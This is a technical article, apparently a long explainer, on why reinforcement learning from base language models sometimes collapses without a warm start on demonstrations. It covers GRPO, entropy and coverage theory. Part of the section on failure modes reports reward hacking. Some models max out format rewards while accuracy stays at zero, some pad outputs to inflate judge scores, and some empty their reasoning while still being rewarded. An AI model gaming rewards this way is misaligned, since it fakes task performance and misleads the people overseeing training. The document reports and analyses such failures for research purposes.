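# Why reinforcement learning from a base model sometimes collapses without a warm start on demonstrations

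## Two starting points for reinforcement learning, and what counts as collapse

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or a piece of one) that could come next. Developers train it in stages. In the first stage, pretraining, the model processes a very large body of text, and training repeatedly adjusts its weights to make the actual next token slightly more probable. The result is a base model, which has had no separate stage of instruction or preference training. In reinforcement learning (RL), which comes later, the model writes its own responses, a scoring rule rates them, and training makes the better-rated ones more likely.

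Many developers train the model to imitate worked examples between pretraining and reinforcement learning. Some skip this stage, and their runs have produced some strong reasoning models, but in other runs the model never improved, stopped using its tools or produced repetitive text. Researchers call nearly all of these failures "collapse", and they disagree about the cause.

### One problem, three kinds of training

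Here is a problem for a ten-year-old. Pens come in packs of 12. Maya buys three packs and gives away 7 pens. How many pens does she keep? The answer is 29.

A base model was trained on thousands of word problems, in many kinds of web text. Given a new one, it may continue with a solution, with another problem, as on a worksheet, or with a parent's complaint about homework. All of these are plausible continuations, so none is a mistake by the standard of pretraining.

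Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) narrows that down with demonstrations, which are worked responses written by a person or another model (the demonstrator) for the model to imitate. One for Maya's pens might read "Three packs of 12 make 36 pens. 36 minus 7 is 29." Training raises the probability of each token in this text given the tokens before it. If the model gave "36" a probability of 0.2 where it appears in the demonstration, the loss for that token is −ln 0.2, or about 1.6. Raising the probability to 0.8 lowers the loss to about 0.2. Every token has the same weight in the loss, so "make" counts as much as "29".

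RL with a checkable reward needs no worked solutions, only a question, a reference answer and a reliable scoring function (Li, Chen and colleagues, *Reinforcement Learning Foundations for Deep Research Systems*, 2025). The model writes several complete responses, or rollouts, and a program gives each one a reward of 1 if its final answer matches 29 and 0 otherwise. Developers often add a format reward for laying out the answer as asked, whether or not it is correct. DeepSeek gave format and correctness equal weight in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025), a set of RL runs on open base models, rewarded only correctness, on the grounds that format rules can hamper exploration in models that struggle with the format at the start.

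Suppose a base model writes four rollouts for the problem about Maya's pens. The first reaches 29 and puts it where the program checks for an answer. The second stops at 36. The third starts writing a new word problem, and the fourth reaches 29 but leaves it mid-sentence, where the program doesn't detect it. The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0.

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the most common RL algorithm in this literature, turns those rewards into a training signal by scoring each rollout against the others for the same prompt:

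advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

The mean reward is 0.25. *ToolRL* (Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues, 2025) calculates the standard deviation by dividing by the number of rollouts, which gives √((0.75² + 3 × 0.25²) / 4), or about 0.433. The successful rollout gets an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433 ≈ 1.73, and each failure gets −0.25 / 0.433 ≈ −0.58. (Some software divides by one less than the number of rollouts, which gives advantages of 1.5 and −0.5.) The update then makes the tokens of the success more probable and the tokens of the failures less probable. A clipping rule discourages large changes in a single update, and many recipes add a penalty for drifting from a reference copy of the model.

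The last rollout's arithmetic is correct, but the update penalizes it exactly as much as the one that went off topic. If all four rollouts had earned the same reward, every advantage would have been zero, making this a zero-signal group.

The starting point matters because RL can only learn from text the model samples, whereas SFT can raise the probability of text the model would never have written unaided. Direct RL, which many papers call "zero RL", begins from the base model, while a warm start means SFT on demonstrations before RL. The best-known direct RL run is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained from DeepSeek-V3-Base with no SFT. DeepSeek-R1, by contrast, began with thousands of demonstrations. About half of the RL-trained research agents from February to September 2025 that Li and colleagues survey skipped the warm start.

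### Pass@k and entropy

The success rate p is the probability that one rollout on a given prompt earns the reward. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k sampled responses is correct. If p is 0.1 on the prompt about Maya's pens, pass@1 is 10% and pass@8 is 1 − 0.9⁸, about 57%.

The choice of k can change which of two models scores higher on a set of problems. A model that always solves half of the problems and never solves the rest has a pass@1 and a pass@8 of 50%. A model that solves every problem three times in ten has a pass@1 of only 30%, but its pass@8 is about 94%. The second model provides far more training signal for RL, because nearly every group of eight attempts contains a success to reinforce, while the first model produces only zero-signal groups.

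Entropy measures how spread out the model's next-token choices are. It equals −Σ p ln p, summed over the possible next tokens, where p is each token's probability. Two tokens with probability 0.5 each give an entropy of 0.69. If their probabilities are 0.99 and 0.01 instead, the entropy drops to 0.056. Training logs usually show the average entropy over the tokens the model writes. When that average gets close to zero, rollouts for the same prompt are almost word-for-word the same, so sampling eight is hardly better than sampling one.

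### Five failures with one name

The simplest failure is a reward that never rises. Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, tested a small model on finding a path through a star-shaped graph with ten arms of ten nodes each. The model never sampled a correct path, and all four RL methods finished with a success rate of zero, even though three of them looked suited to this situation. All four learned the task on a graph with three arms of three nodes, which the model could solve about 20% of the time before training. The methods could therefore train the model when it sometimes succeeded, but on the larger graph they had no successes to learn from.

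The reward can also start higher and then fall. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026), a study of software agents that choose tools with more access than the job needs, reports a run without a warm start whose reward fell quickly to near zero and stayed there. Rewards in that scoring scheme can go below zero, because using a privileged tool too early loses a full point. A rollout that fits none of the named cases gets 0.1 before small adjustments, so a reward near zero is roughly what a model could get by doing very little. A flat curve shows that learning has stopped, but someone has to read the rollouts to find out what the model is doing.

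Entropy collapse happens when rollouts become nearly identical. In *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's book about RL runs on one or a few GPUs, Verma (2026) reports that per-token entropy falls from about 0.4 to below 0.05, typically over steps 20 to 50, while the spread of rewards within each group goes to zero. These numbers come from one person's runs, and Verma recommends that readers measure their own thresholds. The spread of rewards can also vanish when prompts are so easy or so hard that every rollout scores the same, even though the texts still differ. That problem calls for different prompts or different sampling, and a remedy aimed at entropy won't fix it.

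Falling entropy is not a problem in itself, since RL is supposed to concentrate probability on whatever works. *DeReason* (2026) tracked entropy from both starting points. The run with a warm start began at about 0.30 and declined slowly, while the run from the base model began much higher and ended lower. *Long-MDR* (2026), a project on agents for long research tasks, uses a better test, counting a sustained fall in entropy as collapse only when the reward has also stopped rising. But the reward also stops rising when the model has reached its limit. The *Long-MDR* procedure returns to the last checkpoint before the collapse, restarts with a stronger entropy bonus and a lower learning rate, and trains to a new plateau. If the reward climbs past the old plateau, the first one was premature.

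Runaway output is easier to spot. In *OctoThinker*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) gave the same direct RL recipe to two true base models of about three billion parameters each. Qwen2.5-3B-Base's correct responses grew steadily longer, and its scores improved substantially. Llama-3.2-3B-Base's responses grew to the limit of 4,096 tokens. They typically opened with an answer box and then repeated themselves until the limit cut them off. Length alone is weak evidence of collapse, since DeepSeek-R1-Zero's responses also grew throughout training while its accuracy on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The warning sign is responses that reach the token limit with no gain in accuracy, and reading a handful of them is enough to tell whether the model has collapsed.

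*How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025) reports similar failures in Llama base models trained on Countdown, a puzzle where the solver builds an arithmetic expression that equals a target number. The models first settled into a shortcut where they got only the format right. When they got past that, they guessed a single expression and padded it with repeated answers or gibberish. After light SFT on the basic format, Llama-3.2-3B learned in much the same way as the models in the main experiments. This suggests that the format was a large part of what the base model lacked, though the evidence comes from one model on one puzzle.

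These failures can occur together. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026) covers runs that use signals in the model's own output, such as its confidence, as the reward instead of a checker. In one run, accuracy peaked at 16.6% around step 30 and fell to 13.9% by step 160, while responses lengthened from 7,290 to about 8,100 tokens and entropy approached zero. With another of the study's rewards, a penalty for drifting from the reference model changed runaway length into very short responses but did not improve final accuracy.

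A model can stop using tools without the reward curve showing it. *ASTER* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes models that can run code many times while solving a mathematics problem but stop doing so. They reason at length in plain text and run, at most, a trivial check at the end. Because the reward depends on the final answer, it may keep rising, so the number of tool calls per rollout is the better measure of this problem. Zhang and colleagues also tried rewarding only correct answers that came with a tool call. Tool use increased at first, then often fell back to shallow checks. Whether this decline is a failure depends on whether the task requires tools. In these experiments, the run that kept up its tool use also reached the highest accuracy, so the decline was a loss.

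In the remaining failure, the reward rises while true performance stays flat. The usual cause is reward exploitation (also "reward hacking"), in which the model raises the measured reward without doing the intended task any better. Verma describes one form, in which the format reward is at its maximum of 1.0 while accuracy stays at 0. *How2Everything* (2026), a project that trains models to write how-to instructions and uses another model as judge, found that without a control on length, outputs grew to as much as 1.34 to 1.53 times the reference length and scores appeared to improve greatly. In *Adapting Reinforcement Learning with Chain-of-Thought Supervision for Explainable Detection* (2026), a study of hateful memes, Kmainasi, Kutlu and colleagues saw a model shorten or empty its reasoning section while still collecting a high reward, so they added a reward for a minimum length of reasoning.

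Detecting reward exploitation requires a measure of quality that is not part of the reward. Even then, a gap between the reward and this measure does not prove exploitation, because memorisation of the demonstrations can look the same on a chart. Qian and colleagues found that models with a warm start earned higher rewards in training but did worse on two outside benchmarks, and they suspect memorisation.

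### Two traps in the vocabulary

In most papers, "cold start" means SFT before RL. DeepSeek's "cold-start data" were demonstrations, and Li and colleagues use the term for SFT, or for fine-tuning on sampled responses that passed a filter. A few papers use it to mean the opposite, RL without SFT first. Kmainasi and colleagues define the cold-start setting as GRPO without SFT. *RULE* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2025), which trains models to refuse questions about facts they are meant to forget, uses the term for training without demonstrations of refusal.

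Confusion over the term "cold start" can make a result look reversed. On the Berkeley Function Call Leaderboard, a test of tool calling, the 7-billion-parameter model of Qian and colleagues scored 58.38% without a warm start (labeled "GRPO Cold Start") and 39.25% after a warm start on 400 demonstrations (labeled "SFT400+GRPO"). A reader who takes "cold start" in its more common sense, as initial training on demonstrations, would wrongly conclude that demonstrations raised the score by 19 points.

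A test of direct RL also needs a true base model in the arm without demonstrations, but many papers use a model that has already been through post-training. The "raw pretrained model" in *When Lower Privileges Suffice* is Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507, a post-trained reasoning model. In *ASTER*, Zhang and colleagues list the same model among their "base models", though their own table shows it scoring 72.7% on AIME 2025 before they train it. DeepSeek-V3-Base, a much larger model, scored 15.6% on AIME 2024. Prakash and Buvanesh's "base model" is the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. The *ToolRL* and *RULE* experiments also start from instruction-tuned models, and the meme study starts from a vision-language reasoning model.

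Such arms are still informative, but they test only whether demonstrations of this particular task help a model that has already been trained on plenty of others. If the arm without them fails, general instruction training was evidently not enough for the task, and a base model would probably have struggled too. If it succeeds, the result doesn't show whether a base model would have. Some studies avoid this problem by running both kinds of model. Li and colleagues list Search-R1, ReSearch and ZeroSearch, three systems that learn to use search, as having used base and instruction-tuned versions, all without a warm start.

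Even a true base model may have been trained on many worked solutions. Developers increasingly add a mid-training stage, late in pretraining, that uses selected data such as mathematics, worked solutions or instructions. In one experiment, Wang and colleagues mid-trained Llama on a mix of 89% web text, 10% question-and-answer data and 1% instruction data. The result still counts as a base model by the usual definition, though some of its training data closely resembled demonstrations.

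### Four explanations

Researchers have offered four explanations of why direct RL sometimes collapses, or of what a warm start contributes. The first is that the base model succeeds too rarely to learn. Without a correct rollout there is nothing to reinforce, and demonstrations raise the success rate from near zero. The second is that a base model needs a warm start only if its pretraining data contained too little worked reasoning. The third is that training is unstable, for example because the computations that generate the rollouts don't match those that update the model. *Every Attention Matters* (2025) names this mismatch as the root cause of collapse in RL. The fourth is that demonstrations hold the model back by tying it to the demonstrator's way of reasoning. DeepSeek gave this hypothesis as its reason for training R1-Zero without them.

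## The view that the base model succeeds too rarely to learn

On this view, some runs never improve because the base model almost never does the task correctly, so RL has nothing to reinforce, however long the run goes on. A warm start helps because it raises the success rate p enough for RL to improve it further, and nothing else about the demonstrations matters much.

In *RETOOLSQL*, Kakkar, Dhir and colleagues (2026) give this reason for warm-starting a model that turns questions into database queries. They argue that the model assigns almost no probability to correct answers on the hardest questions, so whole groups of sampled answers are wrong and direct RL can't improve the model's performance on those questions.

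This view is attractive because it reduces the problem to one number, the base model's success rate p, which developers can measure before training. It also makes the testable prediction that any other way of raising p should work as well as demonstrations.

### How often a whole group fails

If the model samples G rollouts for a prompt and each succeeds independently with probability p, all of them fail with probability (1 − p)^G. A group in which every rollout fails is a zero-signal group and adds nothing to the reward gradient, as Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) show in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*.

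If a model solves a problem with probability p, all eight attempts in a group fail with probability (1 − p)^8. This probability is 0.5 when p = 1 − 0.5^(1/8), or about 0.083, so a model that solves a problem one time in twelve still learns nothing from about half of its groups on that problem.

The spread of rewards within a group tells the same story more smoothly. A reward of 0 or 1 equals its own square, so the variance within a group is m − m², where m is the group's mean reward. On average m is p, and m² is p² + p(1 − p)/G. Subtracting the second from the first gives the expected variance:

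p(1 − p)(G − 1)/G

This is largest when p is 0.5 and shrinks almost in proportion to p when success is rare.

| Success rate p | All 8 fail | All 16 fail | Expected variance, G = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 99% | 98% | 0.001 |
| 0.01 | 92% | 85% | 0.009 |
| 0.05 | 66% | 44% | 0.045 |
| 0.1 | 43% | 19% | 0.084 |
| 0.5 | 0.4% | under 0.01% | 0.234 |

The success rate p falls quickly as tasks get longer. If a problem needs ten correct steps and a model gets each one right half the time, its success rate is 0.5^10, or about 0.001, and about 98% of its groups of 16 attempts fail entirely. If demonstrations raise the accuracy of each step to 80%, the success rate becomes 0.8^10, or about 0.107, and only about 16% of groups fail entirely. The model is 1.6 times as reliable at each step, but it solves the whole problem about 110 times as often. A modest warm start could therefore be enough for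 a run to succeed when it would otherwise stay flat.

### Why a lone success gives a noisy update

When a group does contain a success, GRPO gives that rollout more weight the fewer others succeeded. Sudalairaj, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) show in *sGPO* that, with 0/1 rewards, each success in a group of G rollouts with n successes gets an advantage of √((G − n)/n). The advantage is 1 when half the rollouts succeed. When only one succeeds, it is √(G − 1), which is 2.65 in a group of eight and 3.87 in a group of 16.

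All of that weight goes onto one rollout, so every token in it becomes more likely, including the false starts and odd phrasing. If there were eight successful rollouts, their quirks would differ and partly cancel out in the average.

A rewarded rollout may also be a lucky guess. Suppose the answer is a whole number below 1,000 and the model guesses when it gets stuck, so about one guess in 1,000 is right. If the model truly solves the problem one time in 1,000, about half of the rewarded rollouts are lucky guesses. If it solves the problem one time in ten, fewer than one in 100 are.

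The total gradient from such a group is also small. In *Train Less, Learn More*, Zhang, Han and colleagues (2026) prove an upper bound on the squared size of the gradient from a group with c correct and m incorrect rollouts. If the rollouts have equal length and there is no penalty for drifting from the reference model, the bound is proportional to cm/(c + m)². For a group of 16 rollouts, that factor is 0.25 when half are correct and 0.059 when only one is.

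Sudalairaj and colleagues nevertheless set the group size G to about 1/p, which gives one success per group on average, because they want the most learning per unit of computation. They accept that a balanced group gives a stronger signal overall, but getting one on a hard prompt would take far too many rollouts. Even with their rule, about 34% of groups contain no success when p is 1/8 and G is 8.

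Beliaev (2026), in *Max Out GRPO Signal*, avoids the inflated weight by not dividing by the standard deviation. Putting the division back lowered accuracy on held-out mathematics problems from 48.2% to 44.1%. This is weak evidence about rare successes because the lower figure comes from one run, with a margin of about three points either way, and because Beliaev's method kept the average success rate near 50% for most of training.

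### What the theory of coverage proves

Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, prove a limit on how much an algorithm can gain by searching for good responses instead of sampling them by chance, as GRPO does. They define a coverage coefficient using the ratio of a response's probability under the best achievable policy to its probability under the starting model. The coefficient is the largest such ratio over all prompts and responses. If the ten-step model above writes the one correct solution with probability 1/1,024, and the best policy writes it nearly every time, the coefficient is about 1,024.

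Their theorem says that the number of samples an algorithm must draw from the model is at least of the order of

min{coverage coefficient, exp(R_max/β)}

Here R_max is the largest possible reward and β is the strength of the penalty for drifting from the starting model. The second term matters when the penalty is strong, because the best policy then stays close to the starting model. The limit applies even if the algorithm can sample from any policy in the class being trained.

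The theorem is narrower than the claim that RL can only reinforce what the model samples. It covers a simplified class of models, in which training adjusts a linear score on fixed features of each response, and it assumes that the best policy belongs to that class. Its limit is also on computation rather than on the number of responses that need a reward. That number can stay small even when coverage is poor, if the algorithm explores actively. This would help a laboratory that pays experts to grade answers, but the computer would still have to search.

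Foster and colleagues also found that, under further assumptions, an algorithm that can go back to a partial response and continue from there needs good coverage only of each token, not of the whole sequence. By analogy, the ten-step model falls short by a factor of 1,024 on the complete solution but only by a factor of two on each step.

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, study what gives a model good coverage. They measure coverage by the probability that a response drawn from a good source is at least N times less likely under the model than under the source. They prove that keeping this probability low is necessary and sufficient for the success of Best-of-N, a method that samples N responses and keeps the best one. If 30% of the source's responses are that much less likely under the model, Best-of-N falls short by roughly 30%, up to constant factors. They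 don't prove a similar result for GRPO, and write only that some form of coverage is "thought to be necessary".

They also show that next-token prediction tends to improve coverage, provided that the model class can represent the training data and the data include good responses to the task. Their setting covers both pretraining and supervised fine-tuning, with some caveats, so the result gives a formal reason why a warm start should help. In their experiments on a graph task, however, further training sometimes made coverage worse even as the model's overall fit to the data kept improving.

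### A correlation and two ablations

Zhang and colleagues, who proved the gradient bound, also tracked a stronger and a weaker version of GRPO across training checkpoints. The share of problems on which every rollout failed had a correlation of −0.86 with each version's test score relative to the better of the two.

That strong correlation is expected, because a weaker model fails more problems in training and also scores lower on the test, whether or not the failed groups held it back. Their main experiment is more informative because they intervened in the training. They made several changes, including giving failing prompts extra rollouts until one succeeded, and together these raised the share of problems with at least one success by 26%. Final accuracy matched or slightly exceeded that of ordinary GRPO, with about half the training compute. In those runs, which included two true base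 models from the Qwen2.5 family, the all-failed groups seem to have wasted compute more than they limited what the model could learn.

*Cell-o1* (Fang, Jin and colleagues, 2025), which trains a model to identify cells, is a much harsher case. Each puzzle lists the most active genes in each of eight to 15 cells from one donor, plus a shuffled list of cell types, and the model has to match each cell to its type. The reward is 1 if every cell is right, 0 if any is wrong and −1 if the format is invalid. Before training, the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct labels 13.5% of cells correctly but gets none of the 1,095 test puzzles entirely right. Random matching would solve an eight-cell puzzle once in 40,320 attempts on average.

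For the warm start, Fang and colleagues sampled eight solutions per puzzle from OpenAI's o1 and kept 3,912 that were correct and well formatted. After RL, their model solved 32.9% of the test puzzles. When they removed the warm start, the reward did not improve usefully and responses grew sharply longer. If the view is correct, training should fail this way when the success rate is close to zero.

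Fang and colleagues describe the starting model as "purely pre-trained", but the only model of that size in their comparison is Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, so it may not have been a true base model. They attribute the failure to persistent formatting errors, although Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct follows the format 94% of the time before any training. If it was the starting model, the all-or-nothing reward is the more likely cause. A reward that gave credit for each correct cell would have varied from the first step. They tried such a reward, with results similar to the main run, but only after a warm start. They did not report a run with partial credit and no demonstrations, which would have tested this view.

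(The puzzles also show that the ten-step arithmetic exaggerates. The trained model labels 68.5% of cells correctly. If the labels were independent, it would solve only about 5% of eight-cell puzzles, and fewer of the larger ones. It solves a third, because some puzzles are much easier than others and each correct label narrows down the rest.)

Kakkar and colleagues, by contrast, started with an instruction-tuned Gemma 4 31B that already answered 71.19% of 1,534 database questions correctly on a single attempt. To build demonstrations for the training questions it never got right in 16 tries, they showed a model the reference query, had it write out the reasoning, and kept the traces whose final query gave the right result. They added the starting model's own correct solutions for easier questions.

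| Training | Single attempt | pass@16 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.19% | 76.9% |
| SFT only | 72.69% | 81.29% |
| Direct RL | 73.66% | 77.2% |
| SFT, then RL | 74.32% | 81.94% |

The pass@16 column is good evidence for the view. Direct RL barely changed the share of questions the model could solve within 16 attempts, while SFT raised it by more than four points and the gain remained after RL. But direct RL didn't collapse here, and it beat SFT alone on single attempts. The warm start added 0.66 points to the final single-attempt score, or about ten questions. That is consistent with the model already succeeding on most questions and having less to gain from demonstrations than the cell model did.

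### Other ways to raise the success rate

If early success is all that a warm start provides, developers should be able to get it in other ways. Researchers have tried several substitutes, usually to avoid the expense of demonstrations rather than to test this view. Most of these attempts started from post-trained models, so a true base model would be a harder test.

The crudest substitute is a larger group. It makes a success more likely to appear, but Li, Tadiparthi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Learning Robust Reasoning through Guided Adversarial Self-Play* that it takes more computation and leaves the success rate unchanged. The ten-step model with p near 0.001 would need about 710 rollouts per prompt for an even chance of at least one success. When Beliaev doubled the group size from eight to 16 while holding total compute fixed, accuracy on hard mathematics problems rose only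 from 30.1% to 31.7%.

A developer can also loosen the checker. The success rate depends on what the checker accepts as well as on what the model can do, as the misplaced 29 in the problem about Maya's pens showed. *SimpleRL-Zoo* compared a correctness-only reward with one that had a strict format rule. The strict rule penalised many correct solutions. Training then pushed the model towards the format without teaching it to answer correctly, and the run collapsed. A more lenient checker raises p for such a model without extra training.

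Easier problems are a more interesting substitute for demonstrations because they contain no worked solutions. Prakash and Buvanesh went back to the star graph with ten arms of ten nodes, on which their small instruction-tuned model had never found a path. They mixed in an equal number of graphs with five arms of five nodes, without changing the algorithm, and the model learned to solve the large graphs. A model trained only on the smaller graphs solved about 65% of the large ones, so most of the skill carried over. They deliberately left out SFT, so the experiment shows that demonstrations were unnecessary for this task, but not that easier problems work as well as demonstrations.

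The order of problems can matter too. Sudalairaj and colleagues sampled eight answers to every training problem in advance, discarded the easiest problems and 90% of those the model never solved, and presented the rest from easy to hard. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a true base model with heavy mathematical pretraining, they matched the accuracy of a standard GRPO variant with 2.5 times less compute. Their method also changed the group sizes, so the saving can't be attributed to the ordering alone.

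Cai and colleagues combined a curriculum with a very small amount of SFT. In each of three rounds, they used up to 256 attempts per problem to find problems at the edge of the model's ability. They picked ten that the model solved only after many attempts and ten that it didn't solve at all, then trained it on a teacher's solutions to those 20 before running RL. Across five models, only one of which (Qwen2.5-7B) is clearly a base model, this raised average pass@256 by 9.8 points, whereas plain RL lowered it by 0.5. The result suggests that a few dozen well-chosen demonstrations can help a lot, although the comparison doesn't separate their effect from that of the choice of RL problems.

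Beliaev provides the best test of this view by using the same worked solutions in different ways. One version fine-tuned the model on them before GRPO. Others gave the model the start of a solution and let it continue, without training it on the supplied text. In the ten-step example, supplying seven steps leaves three for the model to complete and raises the success rate from 0.001 to 0.125.

A fixed-prefix method set the prefix lengths once, before training. Beliaev's adaptive method adjusted them every ten steps to keep the average success rate near 50%, then shortened the prefixes to nothing in the last fifth of training. The experiments used Qwen3-1.7B, a post-trained model, and about 6,800 very hard mathematics problems. Every method had the same training budget, and none got help at test time.

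| Method | Accuracy on held-out problems |
|---|---|
| No training | 22.8% |
| GRPO | 30.1% |
| GRPO, groups of 16 | 31.7% |
| SFT, then GRPO | 33.1% |
| Fixed prefixes | 36.2% |
| Adaptive prefixes | 48.2% |

The adaptive method also solved about 17% of the problems that the original model had failed in all 16 attempts. So a substitute can do better than a warm start, at least for a model that has already had post-training. Much of the gain came from having any successes to learn from. With a target success rate of only 12.5%, the method reached 41.9%, nearly two thirds of the way from plain GRPO to the best result.

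The SFT result comes from one run and one pass over the solutions, so a better-tuned warm start might have narrowed the gap. Because prefixed rollouts are shorter, the adaptive method went through the data about twice, while plain GRPO went through it once. The budget also didn't count the sampling Beliaev used to set the initial prefixes. Prefixes also still depend on demonstrations, because someone has to supply solutions that the model can continue.

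Few-shot prompting needs far fewer demonstrations. In *In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Tool Use in Large Language Models*, Ye, Zhao and colleagues (2026) put three worked examples of tool use into the prompt during RL, later cut them to two and then removed them. Their 3-billion-parameter search model, which began as Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, averaged 40.16% on five question-answering sets, compared with 37.26% for O²-Searcher, a system of the same size that used SFT before RL. Nearly all of that lead comes from one set, TriviaQA. On the other four, the averages are 32.1% and 31.7%. On math problems solved with code, the method scored 64.1% on AIME 2024 and 51.7% on AIME 2025, compared with 67.0% and 49.3% for ReTool, which uses a warm start. Each exam has 30 problems, so both differences amount to less than one problem. In these comparisons, three examples in a prompt did about as well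 as a warm start, but different teams built the systems and the comparisons aren't controlled.

### Rewards that came without learning

The few-shot method also produced a failure that doesn't fit this view well. On the 7-billion-parameter model, Ye and colleagues tried removing the examples more gradually, from three to two to one to none. Accuracy on TriviaQA was 20.8%, compared with 75.4% for the schedule that skipped the one-example stage and 40.8% for the untrained model without search. Ye and colleagues think the extra stage encouraged the model to stop searching too early. Both runs began with the same examples, so a shortage of early successes can't easily explain the failure.

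Prakash and Buvanesh found other cases in which the model had a training signal and still didn't learn the task. When the easier graphs in the training mix had only two arms, the model often checked two arms and gave up, even on graphs with ten. When the easier graphs had arms of only two nodes, it learned to look the answer up in the list of connections. In both mixes the average reward rose to about 0.5, because the model solved the easy half and none of the hard half. Mixing all the sizes together worked, which helps a developer who can't tell in advance which problems are useful.

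They also rewarded intermediate steps, using a second model to estimate whether each step made success more likely. The two models they used for this could solve 65% and 85% of the hard graphs, and gave non-zero advantages about 50% and 60% of the time. The model being trained still never solved a hard graph, and its responses often degenerated into repeated characters or words.

A defender of the view can fairly answer most of these objections, because the model's success rate on the hard task stayed at zero in all of the graph failures, and that is the rate that matters on this view. But this answer makes the view narrower. The early successes have to involve behaviour that the target task also needs, so a reward on some other task or a nonzero gradient is not enough. Demonstrations of the target task provide that behaviour almost automatically.

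Rare success explains why a run on the cell puzzles fails to improve without a warm start, but not why the model's responses grew sharply longer. If every group fails and every advantage is zero, the model should stay roughly as it was. The format penalty shows one way that a group with no correct answers can still change the model. Suppose seven rollouts in a group of eight give wrong answers in the right format and the eighth breaks the format. The rewards are seven zeros and a −1, so each wrong answer in the right format gets an advantage of about +0.38, and training makes all seven more likely.

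## The view that pretraining decides whether a warm start is needed

Two base models with similar initial success rates can reach very different success rates after identical RL training. In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) trained the base models Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B on the Countdown number puzzle. Both began with low accuracy. After 250 steps of RL without a warm start, Qwen solved about 60% of the puzzles and Llama about 30%.

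On this view, base models learn different ways of reasoning from their pretraining text, and RL can only strengthen those that a model already uses some of the time. A warm start supplies the ones that pretraining left out, so a model that already has them doesn't need demonstrations. The success rate still matters, but mostly as an indicator of what was in the pretraining data.

### Four habits

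One Countdown puzzle asks for 32 from the numbers 25, 30, 3 and 4. A solution is (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. A model that writes down one expression and stops will usually miss, so Gandhi and colleagues looked for four habits that help with search:

- verification, or checking a result against the target
- backtracking, or dropping an approach that isn't working and trying another
- subgoal setting, or breaking the problem into steps
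- backward chaining, or working back from the target (32 is 4 × 8, so look for a way to make 8)

Another model, GPT-4o-mini, counted these habits in the responses. Before training, Qwen showed all four much more often than Llama. About 30 steps into RL, Qwen's responses became much longer and more accurate, and it verified and backtracked more often. Llama did little verification or backtracking throughout training. The much larger Llama-3.1-70B generally showed more of the habits but still rarely backtracked, so size only partly made up for the difference.

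Search habits could matter a great deal to RL because they change how often a model succeeds. Suppose a single guess at an expression is right 2% of the time. If a model makes one guess per response and samples four responses per puzzle, as in these experiments, all four fail 92% of the time. A model that checks each guess and moves on, trying ten independent guesses per response, succeeds in 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%, of its responses, so all four fail only 45% of the time. RL can also improve this second model by lengthening its responses to fit more guesses, which wouldn't help a model that makes only one guess.

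### Wrong answers, right habits

Qwen and Llama differ in many ways besides these habits, so Gandhi and colleagues also changed the habits directly. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write solutions to Countdown puzzles using only the habits they specified, then fine-tuned the base models on 1,000 of these solutions before RL. They call this warm start "priming". Llama primed with solutions that included backtracking improved about as much as Qwen under RL. When the demonstrations contained all four habits, RL strengthened backtracking and verification, while the other two faded.

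Two control sets contained no reasoning. One left the reasoning section empty, and the other filled it with placeholder tokens to match the length of the real demonstrations. Llama reached only 30–35% after training on either set, about the same as with no priming. Qwen stopped exploring the habits after training on empty reasoning, so a bad warm start can remove habits that came from pretraining.

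(These controls are hard to square with the Countdown runs in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, where light SFT on the format was enough to get Llama-3.2-3B learning. The format demonstrations there may have contained some real attempts at solving the puzzle.)

Gandhi and colleagues also made a set of demonstrations that showed the same habits but always reached a wrong final answer. After RL, Llama did as well as it had with correct demonstrations. So, at least for one small model on one puzzle, the habits in the demonstrations mattered and the correctness of the answers didn't. This doesn't refute the success-rate view, because a model that learns to search from failed searches will also succeed more often.

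Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Backtracking is Enough?*, tested how much backtracking demonstrations should contain. Search programs wrote the demonstrations, inserting a fixed number of wrong turns before the right solution. They started from the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, so the runs they call "cold-start RL", which skip SFT, do not start from a base model. In Arc 1D, the easiest of the three tasks, the model must find the rule that turns one row of cells into another.

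| Task | Accuracy before training | Best number of backtracks | Final accuracy with that number | Final accuracy with none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arc 1D | 1.8% | 0 | 90.8% | 90.8% |
| Countdown | 0.4% | 1 | 69.7% | 38.9% |
| Sudoku | 0% | 5 | 28.9% | 14.4% |

Cai and colleagues conclude that harder problems need demonstrations with more backtracking. Three tasks are weak evidence for a trend, and the Sudoku results are uneven. Models warm-started on demonstrations with one or ten backtracks degenerated, while the model warm-started on demonstrations with none reached 14.4%. Sudoku does show a clear need for some kind of warm start. Without SFT, the reward stayed at 0.1, the amount given for correct formatting, so the model learned to format its answers but not to solve the puzzles.

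A test on Countdown confirmed that wrong answers in the demonstrations do little harm. Researchers sorted demonstrations from QwQ-32B, a larger reasoning model, into those with correct, incorrect and unreadable answers, and all three sets led to similar rewards under RL. But the reasoning does have to be about the given problem. When the researchers paired each problem with the solution to a different one, accuracy after RL was 0% on all three tasks. The model had learned to link the questions with the mismatched solutions so strongly that RL couldn't undo it.

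Demonstrations can also help in ways other than teaching search habits. Cai and colleagues warm-started a fresh copy of a model on short, correct solutions from copies that had already been through RL. These solutions contained little backtracking, yet they improved the final result on six of eight tasks. The exceptions were Countdown and Sudoku, the two classic search problems.

### Repairing Llama before RL

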